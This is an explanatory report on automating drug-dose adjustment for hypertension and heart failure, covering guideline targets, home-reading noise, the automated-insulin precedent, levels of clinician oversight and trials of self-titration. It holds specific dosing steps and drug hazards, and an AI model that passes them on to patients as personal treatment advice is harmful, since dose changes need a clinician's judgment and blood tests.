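# Autonomous management of hypertension and heart failure: oversight, alerting and the evidence for reducing clinician involvement

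## What managing hypertension and heart failure involves

Hypertension is persistently high blood pressure. In heart failure, the heart pumps or fills too poorly to meet the body's needs. Most patients have either condition for life, and clinicians treat both mainly with drugs, raising the doses in steps over weeks or months while monitoring blood pressure, symptoms and blood tests. Much of this work follows written rules. Software can now collect readings from a patient's home, compare them with those rules and propose the next dose. Some developers want it to change the dose itself and call a clinician only when something looks wrong. This raises questions about how safely software can adjust these drugs, how people should oversee it, and what evidence would justify involving them less.

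### Blood pressure and its targets

A blood pressure reading has two numbers, both in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). The higher, systolic pressure, is the pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts, and the lower, diastolic pressure, is the pressure between beats. High blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, but the damage builds up over years and appears as strokes, heart attacks, kidney disease and heart failure. *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025), issued jointly by thirteen US medical societies, reports that the risk of cardiovascular events roughly doubles for each additional 20 mm Hg of systolic and 10 mm Hg of diastolic pressure. It defines hypertension as an average of 130/80 or more.

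Treatment aims to bring a patient's average blood pressure below a target, which is 130/80 for most US adults. Jones and colleagues encourage patients at higher cardiovascular risk to go below 120 systolic. According to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025), US societies lowered the target from 140/90 in 2017, largely because of a trial called SPRINT. The review *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management* reports that the 2024 European cardiology guideline still defines hypertension as 140/90 or more but aims for 120–129 systolic in most treated adults. The guideline accepts a looser target, such as below 140/90, for frail patients, people aged 85 or older, and those who have symptoms from a drop in blood pressure when they stand up. Software that applies a single target to everyone would therefore overtreat some of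 the patients most likely to fall.

### Heart failure and ejection fraction

The European Society of Cardiology (2026), announcing its new guidelines, describes heart failure as a syndrome, meaning a set of signs and symptoms with many possible causes. Typical symptoms are breathlessness, tiredness and swollen legs, because fluid collects in the lungs and tissues. EMJ's *Updated Heart Failure Guidance* (2026) reports the guidelines' estimates that 1 to 3% of adults have the condition and that fewer than 60% of patients are alive five years after diagnosis. A patient may be stable for months and then decompensate, meaning they worsen enough to need urgent treatment, usually with a build-up of fluid.

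Clinicians sort patients by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) pumps out with each beat. A weak, enlarged ventricle that holds 150 ml and pumps out 45 ml has a reduced ejection fraction of 30%. A stiff ventricle might fill with only 80 ml and pump out 48 ml. Its ejection fraction of 60% is normal, but it holds too little blood, and the patient can be just as breathless. This is called heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. Because the ejection fraction looks normal, doctors need other evidence to diagnose it, and The Hospitalist lists abnormal structure or function of the ventricle and signs of raised filling pressure.

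Treatment of heart failure depends on ejection fraction. For reduced ejection fraction, the 2022 US heart failure guideline, summarised in Guideline Central's *Heart Failure* (2022), recommends four classes of drug. *Management of Heart Failure* (2023), a digest of the same guideline for family doctors, estimates that these could reduce deaths by 73% compared with no treatment. The estimate combines results from separate drug trials, since no trial has withheld all four classes from one group. For preserved ejection fraction, the 2022 recommendations were fewer and weaker. The evidence has since grown, and epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026) reports that the new European guideline recommends two of the classes, SGLT2 inhibitors and mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, at every ejection fraction. Even so, the American College of Cardiology's *Updated ACC Expert Consensus Decision Pathway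 Addresses Management of HFpEF* (2026) describes the preserved form as a disorder of several organ systems, tied to abdominal fat, inflammation and metabolism, with distinct types of patient who need individual care. Standard rules therefore suit the preserved form less well than the reduced form.

The border between the two has also just moved in Europe. Until August 2026, European guidelines kept a middle group for ejection fractions of 41–49%. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) has merged it into the reduced group, which now covers everything below 50%. The 2022 US guideline keeps the middle group and gives it weaker recommendations, and HCPLive (2026) notes that this year's American pathway still works within that guideline. Wellbelove (2026), in *Global HF consensus overhauls LVEF-based classification*, reports an international consensus that moves away from "arbitrary" cut-offs.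 A patient with an ejection fraction of 45% can therefore be classified differently in Europe and the US. Someone has to choose which guideline a piece of software follows, and update the software when that guideline changes.

### The cycle of routine care

Routine care goes round a loop: measure, interpret, change a drug, check the blood, measure again.

*Home blood pressure monitoring*, a European position paper by Parati, Stergiou and colleagues (2021), recommends that patients take two readings every morning and two every evening for three to seven days, which gives 12 to 28 readings to average. Parati and colleagues prefer an upper-arm cuff that stores or transmits its results. They suggest three readings at a time for patients with atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, because an irregular heartbeat makes pressure vary from beat to beat. Jones and colleagues advise against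 relying on cuffless devices, including smartwatches, until they are more accurate. Patients with heart failure usually weigh themselves as well, because rapid weight gain often means fluid is building up.

An average home reading of 137/84 in a treated patient may mean that the dose is too low, or that she misses tablets, holds her arm badly during the reading or has started a painkiller such as ibuprofen, which makes the body retain salt. Jones and colleagues estimate that up to half of patients no longer take their blood pressure drugs as prescribed after a year. A larger dose is the right response only if the current one is too low, and the home readings look the same in every case.

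The third step is titration, which means changing a drug's dose in steps until the target is reached or side effects prevent further increases. In hypertension, the clinician raises doses or adds drugs until the patient's average blood pressure falls below a target. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the target is instead the dose that prolonged lives in the trials, though low blood pressure can limit how far the dose is raised. A patient whose blood pressure is already 118/70 may therefore still need more of a drug that lowers it. The recommended heart failure drugs, each raised to its target dose if the patient tolerates it, are usually called guideline-directed medical therapy.

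Jones and colleagues call for blood tests two to four weeks after a patient starts or changes the dose of a diuretic, an ACE inhibitor, an ARB or a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist. The tests cover potassium, sodium and creatinine, a waste product used to estimate how well the kidneys filter. Interpreting the results takes some knowledge of the drugs, because several classes lower the filtration estimate by up to 30% in the short term, and this dip is associated with better kidney function in the long run. Stopping the drug at the first drop would therefore be a mistake, though a less serious one than ignoring a lasting drop of more than 30%. Patients with uncontrolled hypertension should have monthly follow-up until they reach their target.

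The main drug classes can go wrong in different ways:

| Drug class, with an example | Main use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thiazide-type diuretics (chlorthalidone) | Hypertension | Low sodium or potassium; higher blood sugar; gout |
| ACE inhibitors (lisinopril) | Both | High potassium; kidney failure if both kidney arteries are narrow; angioedema, a dangerous swelling of face and throat; harm to a fetus |
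| ARBs (losartan) | Both | Much the same as ACE inhibitors; the two together raise the risk of kidney injury |
| Dihydropyridine calcium channel blockers (amlodipine) | Hypertension | Leg swelling that grows with the dose |
| Beta blockers (bisoprolol) | Heart failure; second-line in hypertension | Slow heartbeat; narrowed airways in asthma; danger after a sudden stop |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (spironolactone) | Heart failure; resistant hypertension | High potassium, above all with weak kidneys; breast growth in men |
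| Loop diuretics (furosemide) | Fluid in heart failure | Low potassium; dehydration that strains the kidneys |
| ARNi (sacubitril with valsartan) | Heart failure | Low blood pressure; high potassium; angioedema |
| SGLT2 inhibitors (dapagliflozin) | Heart failure | Genital infections; fluid loss; rarely, ketoacidosis, an acid build-up in the blood |

The warnings for blood pressure drugs follow Jones and colleagues, and those for ARNi and SGLT2 inhibitors come from the drugs' labels. Some of the listed side effects resemble symptoms of the disease. For example, leg swelling from amlodipine looks like fluid retention from heart failure, and a system that prescribed a diuretic for it would be treating one drug's side effect with another drug.

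Many of the dangerous entries also cannot be detected from home. A cuff can show a fall in blood pressure but not a rise in potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm without warning symptoms. A system that used only home readings would therefore record the benefit of its decisions but miss much of the harm.

In the trials that Jones and colleagues reviewed, aiming for a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg caused one extra case of low blood pressure for every 508 patients and one extra electrolyte disturbance for every 3,222. These rates are reassuring, but staff in the trials watched patients closely. The rates also apply to hypertension, whereas patients with heart failure often have poor kidney function and take several potassium-raising drugs at once.

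### How many patients go without

Hypertension is so common that even a small failure rate in managing it affects many people. A national survey of 2017–2020, cited by Jones and colleagues, found it in 46.7% of US adults, about 115 million people. According to US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures reported by Patient Care Online (2025), 68.3% of adults on treatment have a pressure below 140/90, and 22.5% have reached the recommended 130/80. The article does not make clear whether the second figure also covers only treated adults, so part of the gap may come from different denominators. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* notes that the preference for still lower pressures may increase the number of people already on treatment who qualify for more of it.

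Only about 1% of eligible heart failure patients were on target doses of at least three of the four drug classes, according to a press release from Atman Health (2026). This figure needs caution because the company is developing software to adjust these drugs and attributes the figure to "major patient registries" without naming any. Not every patient below target is undertreated, since low blood pressure, high potassium or weak kidneys are good reasons not to make many dose increases. But even if the true share on target were several times higher, most patients would still be below the doses that the trials tested.

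The way doses are adjusted explains a good part of this. On typical schedules, the four drug classes together have about ten dose levels, so a cautious clinician who moves one step at a time needs about ten contacts with the patient, most with a blood test. According to Atman, 7.7 million Americans have heart failure.

Specialists are also unevenly spread. A 2024 research letter by Jeong Hwan Kim, Haider Warraich and colleagues in the Journal of the American College of Cardiology found no cardiologist in 1,454 of 3,143 US counties, or 46.3%, as Cardiovascular Business' *The cardiologist shortage is here* reports. The average round trip to the nearest cardiologist was 87.1 miles from those counties and 16.3 miles from the rest, and life expectancy was a year shorter in the counties without one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *No Practicing Cardiologist in Nearly Half of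 US Counties* (2024). But only about 22 million people, roughly one American in fifteen, live in those counties, which are also poorer and more rural than average, and this could account for much of the difference in life expectancy. Most patients below their target doses must live in counties that do have cardiologists. They lack appointments, or anyone whose job is to make the next small change in dose. Warraich now manages ADVOCATE, a programme in which ARPA-H, a US federal research agency, pays for AI agents meant to take on part of that job.

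Software could supply the missing contacts, but it would do less for patients who stop taking their tablets because of cost or side effects, or who cannot get to a laboratory.

### Four degrees of human involvement

"Autonomous" covers several arrangements. A hypothetical 58-year-old patient with hypertension takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day. Her home blood pressure readings average 137/84 over a week, and her last blood tests were normal. The usual dose is 10 to 40 mg a day, so the obvious next step is to increase hers to 20 mg, with a blood test in two to four weeks and new blood pressure readings after a month.

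If the system only advises, it shows her doctor the average and suggests a higher dose. The doctor opens her record, decides for himself and writes the prescription. If he is too busy to look, her dose doesn't change.

Under prior approval, the system prepares the whole order: the 20 mg prescription, the laboratory request and a message to the patient. Nothing takes effect until the doctor accepts it. This saves him most of the work and leaves him to check a decision rather than make one.

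A system can also change a prescription first and have a doctor review it later. For example, it sends the prescription on Monday, and the patient takes the new dose on Tuesday. On Friday the doctor reviews the week's changes and reverses any he disagrees with. He still sees every change, but a wrong one could harm the patient in the days before the review.

Under alert-only oversight, the system sends prescriptions without a clinician reviewing them. Automated insulin dosing already works much like this for some people with diabetes. If a patient's potassium comes back at 4.6 mmol/L, within the normal range, the system carries on. If it is 5.7, a named nurse or doctor gets an alert with a time limit for reviewing the case. The protection a clinician provides therefore depends on which conditions trigger an alert.

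One product may use several of these arrangements at once. Its operating limits are the patients, drugs, doses and readings for which it may act without prior approval. For example, they could let it raise a lisinopril dose slightly but require approval before it starts spironolactone.

Her pressure may instead have risen because she had started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking ibuprofen with an ACE inhibitor can injure the kidneys, so she needs a different painkiller more than she needs 20 mg of lisinopril. A doctor who receives only advice might ring her and learn about the ibuprofen. A doctor with forty prepared orders to review sees normal blood tests and a sensible dose, and may well accept the order because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. A doctor who reviews the change on Friday may find nothing, because the blood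 test comes later. Software that asks every patient about painkillers before every increase might do better than all three doctors. If the software does not ask, alert-only oversight has to wait for the blood test. If she skips the test, there will be no alert unless the designers made a missing result a trigger too.

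## Which treatment decisions can be automated

### Automated insulin dosing

Insulin delivery is the main precedent for software that changes drug doses by itself. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to replace it day and night. In September 2016 the FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first device to automate part of that work. A sensor measures glucose under the skin every five minutes, and software gives or withholds insulin through a pump the patient wears.

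The 670G adjusts only background insulin, the low, steady supply the body needs between meals. Users still have to request a dose when they eat. The FDA approved the device for people aged 14 or older and warned that it was unsafe for children aged six or younger and for anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day.

In the trial behind the approval, 123 people wore the device for two weeks with automatic dosing off, then for three months with it on. None had severe low glucose, ketoacidosis or any other serious adverse event, but there was no separate control group. Even with no events among 123 people, the true risk over three months could have been as high as 2.4%. The FDA therefore had limited evidence on rare harms, and it required Medtronic to run a further study after approval. The review took three months, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic gets FDA approval for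 automated insulin delivery device* (2016).

Years of preparation probably helped. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its 300 virtual patients, a third of them children, and its models of sensor and pump errors. Engineers could use it to simulate rare failures that would be unsafe to cause in a real patient. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that early versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A controller that passed in simulation could therefore still go wrong every morning in a real patient.

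*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* reports that the FDA followed with guidance on trial design in 2012 and regulated these systems in class III, its highest-risk category. The FDA later created regulatory routes for separate parts that work together. *A narrative commentary about interoperability in medical devices and data* dates the route for sensors to 2018, the route for pumps to 2019, and the approval of a controller app to 2023. Engineers also divide the software into modules. One module may only prevent low glucose, so that it keeps working if another fails. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* calls this design essential for "graceful degradation".

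### How blood pressure and heart failure differ

Drugs for hypertension and heart failure lack most of the features that made insulin manageable.

| | Background insulin | Hypertension drugs | Heart failure drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of measurement | Every 5 minutes | Usually 4 readings a day for 3 to 7 days, then a gap | Daily weight, pulse and blood pressure; symptoms when the patient reports them |
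| Accuracy | Average error of about 10% | Single readings scatter by 11–12 mm Hg | Weight is a weak guide to filling pressure |
| Time for the drug to act | Minutes to hours | Up to about 4 weeks for the full effect | Hours for diuretics; months for much of the benefit of other drugs |
| Delivery by software | Yes, through the pump | No, the patient takes tablets | No, the patient takes tablets |
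| Blood tests before a change | None for each dose | Potassium and kidney function for several classes; none for amlodipine | Potassium and kidney function for most classes |
| Speed of harm from a wrong dose | Hours | Days to weeks if too high; years if too low | Hours to weeks |

An insulin controller that gives slightly too much can cut delivery a few minutes later, when glucose starts to fall. Software that raises a lisinopril dose has to wait about a month to learn the result, so it can correct itself perhaps a dozen times a year. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company Altitude, argues that chronic disease suits reinforcement learning (software that learns from the results of decisions) because each patient generates dozens to hundreds of decisions a year and the results are measurable. That is many decisions compared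 with a hospital stay for sepsis, the usual subject of such research, but very few compared with insulin dosing.

Automated insulin delivery depends on the pump as much as the sensor, because when the controller withholds a dose, the patient doesn't receive it. But if software sends a patient a message to stop taking lisinopril, she still has the tablets at home and may take another before she reads it. The software also has no record of whether she took the last one unless she reports it or uses a device that records it.

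When a treatment mistake causes harm slowly, a clinician has more time to catch it than with an insulin error, but it can also go uncorrected for weeks if nobody is monitoring the patient.

Heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction is a further complication because treatment aims for a target dose rather than a target blood pressure. Singh and colleagues therefore find "no clean numerical control region" for it. No home reading shows whether a larger dose is prolonging the patient's life. This makes the software's task easier in one respect, because it doesn't have to detect a small improvement, only signs that the patient can't tolerate the dose, such as a slow pulse, dizziness with low blood pressure or rising potassium.

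### How many readings a dose change needs

Suppose that software compares a patient's average systolic pressure before and after a dose change. If single readings vary with a standard deviation σ, and the readings are independent, the number needed in each period to distinguish a difference *d* from chance with 95% confidence is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 × σ / *d*)²

The formula includes a factor of 2 because both averages contain error. With a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg and a difference of 5 mm Hg, it gives 30.7, so 31 readings are needed before and 31 after.

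Real readings are noisier. *The importance of experience* (Morris, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 225 patients from TASMINH4, a British trial in which general practitioners adjusted drugs using home readings. Systolic readings within a single week had an average standard deviation of 11.8 mm Hg in the first month and 11.0 in the sixth. At 11.8, the requirement rises to 43 readings in each period, or 11 days at four readings a day. Even then, the comparison would miss a true change of exactly 5 mm Hg half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. Detecting that change 80% of the time takes 88 readings, or 22 days, in each period. Doubling the dose of a single drug often lowers systolic pressure by less than 5 mm Hg, which would take longer still to detect.

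The formula is also optimistic, because readings from the same week are not independent. A patient who slept badly, caught a cold or put the cuff on wrongly may get high readings all week, and taking more readings repeats the same error. If every pair of readings in a period has a correlation ρ, then *n* readings are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 28 readings in a week are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones, and taking more that week could never raise this above ten.

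*How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?* (Rose, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two British trials, TASMINH4 and HOMEBP, to estimate how much a patient's monthly result varies around the true pressure. It includes only readings from periods when the patient's drugs hadn't changed. In its model, the standard deviation for a TASMINH4 patient was 5.1 mm Hg, whereas the average of 28 independent readings would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2. With a standard deviation of 5.1, two monthly results have to differ by about 14 mm Hg before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 58-year-old whose readings averaged 137 could have a true systolic pressure anywhere from about 127 to 147.

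This creates a risk of treating random variation in readings. For a patient with a true systolic pressure of 130 and a British home threshold of 135, Rose and colleagues estimate an 18% chance of a raised result at six months, and about three in four of those results would be false. At three months, almost all raised results would be false. If software checked this patient every month and raised the dose at the first result above 135, the chance of a needless increase within six months would be roughly 60%, assuming that errors in different months are unrelated.

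Software can reduce the problem by using more of a patient's past readings. In the two trials, average blood pressure drifted by only 0.1 to 0.2 mm Hg a month while patients' drugs stayed the same, so older readings stay informative until someone changes the dose. A patient averaging 132 mm Hg needs more readings before anyone alters her treatment, but one averaging 152 does not, because her pressure is clearly too high.

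Taking more readings won't correct for an inaccurate cuff. Rose and colleagues cite a check of 331 home monitors in British practices, in which 76% were within 3 mm Hg of a reference device. They also note that systolic pressure is about 5 to 10 mm Hg higher in winter than in summer, so a dose that suits a patient in January may be too strong in July.

Morris and colleagues suggest that three days of readings may be enough for patients who have monitored themselves for six months. In the 84 patients they used to test this, the three-day average was almost unbiased, at 0.3 mm Hg above the longer reference, but individual patients' averages differed from it by 2.9 mm Hg in one direction or the other. That error may be good enough for reassurance, but it is large compared with the effect of a dose change. Many patients also supply too little data for either method. Only 225 of the 788 patients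 in the trial's self-monitoring groups submitted at least 12 readings over two or more days in each of the three months studied.

Clinic blood pressure targets need to be converted for use with home readings. Jones and colleagues note that the trials in which lower blood pressure prevented cardiovascular events used clinic readings, not home readings, to adjust drugs. They treat a home reading of 135/85 as equivalent to 140/90 in the clinic, but treat 130/80 as the same in both settings. Software that applied the clinic threshold of 140/90 to home readings would undertreat some patients.

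### Whether cuffless devices can supply the readings

Watches and wristbands that measure blood pressure all day could ease the shortage of data. Most cuffless devices shine light into the skin and estimate pressure from the pulse wave. Cohen and Brady (2025) explain in *Top Things to Know* that the result often represents a change from an earlier cuff reading, so an error in that reading carries over. Movement, posture and the height of the sensor relative to the heart also affect accuracy, but most validation takes place soon after calibration, with people sitting still.

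Good average accuracy can hide large individual errors. Jones and colleagues describe a review of 15 devices with an average systolic difference of only 3.4 mm Hg from the reference. But *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* (Skalidis, Maurizi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 31 adults in which readings from a popular wearable ranged from about 30 mm Hg below to 30 mm Hg above those from a standard 24-hour cuff monitor. The wearable detected only about half of the high pressures. With another device, the error grew as the patient's pressure moved further from its value at calibration. That is a serious fault in a device meant to guide titration, because treatment is meant to change the pressure.

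Jones and colleagues advise against using cuffless devices for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA has not ruled the devices out, and in January 2026 it proposed tests for them in draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*. The draft recommends checking accuracy just after set-up, over the period for which the maker claims accuracy, and after a change in blood pressure. In each test, the average error should be no more than 5 mm Hg and its standard deviation below 8 mm Hg.

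These tests would catch some of the worst faults, but they are not designed to show that a device can track the change in blood pressure after a dose adjustment. The draft defines a large systolic change as at least 15 mm Hg, three times the 5 mm Hg change in the example above. A device whose errors average zero, with a standard deviation just under 8 mm Hg, would still be wrong by more than 5 mm Hg about half the time.

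Many patients will own wearables that never go through such tests. In 2025 the FDA treated products that estimate blood pressure as inherently medical devices. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026), the agency now judges them by what their makers claim. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists conditions for treating a blood pressure wearable as a wellness product, including that its values have been validated and that the maker doesn't imply medical use. Software that draws readings from a patient's phone therefore has to identify which device produced each one and exclude wellness readings from dosing decisions.

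### Weight and implanted pressure sensors

In heart failure, the most useful measurement is often the filling pressure, the pressure in the left ventricle as it fills with blood. High filling pressure backs up into the lungs and pushes fluid into them, which makes the patient breathless. Bathroom scales are cheap and easy to use, but they measure body weight, not filling pressure.

Body weight is an unreliable guide to filling pressure. A gain of one kilogram may be a litre of retained fluid or a large meal with drinks. A patient who is losing muscle and fat may retain two litres of fluid with no change in weight. Filling pressure can also rise without weight gain when blood moves from the veins of the abdomen into the chest. In a stiff ventricle, as in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, a little extra blood is enough to produce a large rise in pressure. Rapid weight gain is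 still worth investigating, but a stable weight doesn't show that filling pressure is normal.

A cardiologist can use a catheter to implant a pressure sensor in the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs. The patient then takes a reading at home each day. The diastolic pressure in this artery usually approximates the left ventricle's filling pressure. It often begins to rise weeks before symptoms appear and can fall within days of a larger diuretic dose, so the readings show whether the dose change worked. In trials of this approach, clinicians rather than software made the treatment changes, and most trials found fewer hospital admissions for heart failure.

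The sensor requires an invasive procedure, and its calibration can drift. Disease of the lung's blood vessels can raise the reading even when the left ventricle is filling normally. The sensor also does not measure potassium or kidney function, so a diuretic dose that lowers the pressure as intended could still be harming the patient.

### Sorting the decisions

The easiest decisions to automate are operational ones that don't change a dose, such as arranging a blood test or contacting a patient who has stopped sending readings. Singh and colleagues separate these from clinical actions, such as prescribing. An unnecessary phone call does little harm, and a blood test may prevent a bad prescription. Software could take most of these operational actions without prior approval.

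The drug change best suited to automation is increasing the dose of a drug that the patient already takes and tolerates. An example is raising amlodipine from 5 to 10 mg in a patient whose systolic pressure has averaged 150 mmHg for two months. The measurement is clear, the dose is standard, the drug requires no blood test, and the patient can report the most likely side effect, leg swelling. Increasing lisinopril is slightly harder to automate because it requires a recent potassium and kidney function result, and another after the change. The software should also ask about missed tablets and new painkillers, change one drug at a time, and wait for the full effect before making another change.

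Starting spironolactone, or another drug that needs potassium and kidney tests, is less suitable for automation. Nobody yet knows how the patient will react, home readings can't detect the main danger, a harmful change in potassium or kidney function, and the patient has to get to a laboratory for the tests. Jones and colleagues also advise against ACE inhibitors, ARBs and mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists for anyone planning a pregnancy, and the patient's record may not mention such plans. The rules for starting these drugs are mostly numerical, though, and software may apply them more consistently than a busy doctor. Software can arrange the tests and prepare the order, with a clinician approving the first prescription. Later dose increases could need less supervision if the system can't make them without a new test result.

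Some diuretics, like insulin, act quickly and briefly. A dose of furosemide starts working in about an hour and wears off the same day, so a short course is easy to reverse. But too little leaves fluid in the lungs and too much can injure the kidneys, so a clinician should approve any change based on weight alone. Small, temporary automated changes within set limits would be more reasonable to test if the system had daily readings from an implanted sensor and recent blood tests.

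A clinician should decide which drugs to stop in a frail patient. For example, an 84-year-old on three drugs may average 128 mmHg systolic at home, which meets the usual US target, but have fallen twice in the past month. Her home readings alone would give software no reason to act. Parati and colleagues suggest a home systolic target of 140 to 150 mmHg for frail, very elderly people, but say that it needs more evidence. The clinician has to weigh her risk of a stroke against her risk of a broken hip, and ask which worries her more. The choice of drug also matters, since stopping a beta blocker suddenly is dangerous and withdrawing a heart failure drug may remove a survival benefit. Software could hold back a planned increase in treatment and alert the clinician the same day.

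Decisions about new symptoms are the least suitable for automation, because the right treatment depends on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. Breathlessness in a patient with heart failure could come from fluid, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or anaemia, and a larger diuretic dose helps with only the first. Symptoms can also change how urgently a patient with high blood pressure needs care. Jones and colleagues advise prompt outpatient treatment for a reading above 180/120 when there is no sign of acute organ damage, but a patient with the same reading and chest pain or sudden confusion needs emergency care. Software can ask about those symptoms and direct the patient to emergency care at once, but it shouldn't try to treat the cause by changing the patient's tablets.

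## Randomised trials of drug adjustment by protocol

In two British trials, written plans replaced some consultations about doses. Patients with hypertension raised their own doses at home, following steps they had agreed in advance with their general practitioner (GP). In a third trial, software averaged the home readings and emailed the prescriber when the next step was due. These trials provide the best randomised evidence on whether fixed rules can guide titration, although people made nearly all the decisions.

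### One self-titration plan, step by step

*Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of telemonitoring and self-management* (McManus, Bray and colleagues, 2009) details a typical plan, used in TASMINH2, a trial in general practices in the English West Midlands. The patient and GP agreed two steps, each a single change, either a higher dose or one additional drug, and the GP chose the drugs. Patients then measured their blood pressure every day for the first week of each month, and a modem sent the readings to the research team. The home target was 130/85 or lower, or 130/75 or lower for patients with diabetes or chronic kidney disease.

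Suppose a patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day. Her GP has written down 20 mg of lisinopril as step one and an added 5 mg of amlodipine as step two. Her year might go like this:

- **January:** Five readings are above target. She changes nothing yet.
- **February:** Four readings are above target. Four or more high readings in each of two consecutive months call for a change, so she moves to 20 mg of lisinopril.
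- **March:** Two readings are high, and she carries on as before.
- **April and May:** Both months have at least four high readings, so she adds the amlodipine.
- **June and July:** If her readings are still high, she has no steps left and returns to her GP, who writes a new two-step plan.

A very high or very low reading in any month takes her out of the plan, and her practice has to check it.

Requiring two high monthly averages in a row makes random variation less likely to trigger a needless increase. In the earlier example of a patient whose true systolic pressure is 130, it cuts the chance of a needless increase within six months from roughly 60% to about 10%. It also delays treatment, so a patient who needs both steps waits about four months for the second.

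Software that copied this plan would have the same gaps. The plan only adds treatment, since readings below target lead to more monitoring and not to a lower dose. It also leaves blood tests to the GP's discretion, so the steps do not ensure that the patient has her potassium checked after the lisinopril increase. The steps also do not include a question about missed tablets or new painkillers.

In the trial, people filled these gaps. The research team trained patients in at least two sessions and assessed them before letting them change their own drugs. Patients who did not seem able to manage the plan could monitor their blood pressure but not adjust treatment. Practices received a monthly summary of the readings, so a GP could notice a problem and step in.

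### Results of the hypertension trials

TASMINH2 randomised 527 patients to self-management or usual care. In the main report (*The Lancet*, 2010), systolic blood pressure fell by 3.7 mm Hg more with self-management than with usual care at six months, and by 5.4 mm Hg more at 12 months.

TASMIN-SR tested the method in patients with a history of stroke, coronary heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Its protocol, *Targets and self-management for the control of blood pressure*, notes that earlier work suggested a smaller effect in such patients, but the effect turned out to be larger. *A Web-Based Self-Titration Program to Control Blood Pressure* (Kao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a difference of 8.8 mm Hg at 12 months. That estimate includes imputed values for the nearly one-fifth of the 552 patients who had no reading at the end.

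HOME BP moved the method online and gave the decision back to a clinician. In *Home and Online Management and Evaluation of Blood Pressure (HOME BP)*, McManus, Little and colleagues (2021) describe how a GP or nurse prescriber agreed three possible drug changes with each patient. Patients entered their readings for one week a month, and the software calculated the average. After two consecutive months above target, it emailed the prescriber a request to make the next planned change. The prescriber could decline, so each change needed a clinician's prior approval.

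In the TASMINH4 trial, reported in *Efficacy of self-monitored blood pressure, with or without telemonitoring* (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2018), GPs could adjust any drug as they saw fit, with no agreed plan. One group of patients posted their home readings to the practice, a second texted them to a system that averaged them for the GP, and a third had usual care based on clinic readings.

In the Taiwanese trial by Kao and colleagues, physicians set each patient's target and explained a tailored titration plan. Each day, patients recorded their blood pressure on a website and the research team reviewed the readings. Physicians gave instructions for dose changes each month, online or in the clinic, so the patients were not adjusting their drugs alone.

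| Trial | Patients | Who made each dose change | Systolic difference from usual care | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASMINH2 | 527 | Patient, from steps agreed with the GP | 5.4 mm Hg lower at 12 months | Leg swelling in 32%, against 22% with usual care; otherwise similar |
| TASMIN-SR | 552 | Patient, from steps agreed with the GP | 8.8 mm Hg lower at 12 months | No clear excess |
| HOME BP | 622 | Prescriber, after an email from the software | 3.4 mm Hg lower at 12 months | Similar |
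| TASMINH4 | 1,182 | GP, with no fixed plan | 3.5 mm Hg lower with posted readings, 4.7 with telemonitoring, at 12 months | Similar |
| Taiwanese web programme | 222 | Patient, with monthly instructions from a physician | 27.8 mm Hg lower at six months | None reported |

The British results are modest but consistent. McManus and colleagues estimate that the blood pressure differences in TASMINH4 would cut strokes by about 20% and coronary heart disease by about 10%, although the trial was too small to measure either effect. These differences took little extra treatment. At the end of the year, patients in the telemonitoring group were taking an average of 0.13 more drugs than those in usual care, or about one extra drug for every eight patients, and some were on higher doses.

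In HOME BP, average systolic pressure fell by 13.3 mm Hg in the group using the software, but it also fell by 9.8 mm Hg in usual care. Part of the fall in both groups was probably due to chance, since patients entered the trial because their readings were high that day, and part to the drug review that everyone had at the start. Without a comparison group, readers could easily have attributed the whole 13.3 mm Hg to the software.

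Among the British trials, the effect was largest in TASMIN-SR and TASMINH2, the two in which patients acted without a prescriber approving each step. Their lower blood pressure targets could explain the whole pattern. The home target was 120/75 in TASMIN-SR, 130/85 in TASMINH2 and 135/85 for most patients in HOME BP, and the effect shrank in the same order. None of these trials gave everyone the same target and plan and randomised only the approval step, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

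The Taiwanese result is too large to take at face value. The model reported by Kao and colleagues implies that systolic pressure fell by about 20 mm Hg in the web group and rose by about 8 mm Hg in usual care. Yet the web group's total drug dose fell slightly, so larger doses cannot explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that patients changed their habits and took their tablets more reliably. That is possible, but such changes would rarely lower systolic pressure by 20 mm Hg in people who started at 143. Patients' ratings of their own health, on a scale from 0 to 100, also improved by 37 points relative to usual care, which is a large change for a condition that seldom causes symptoms. The paper describes the trial as double-blind, but one group had four weeks of training on a website and the physicians knew which patients were in that group.

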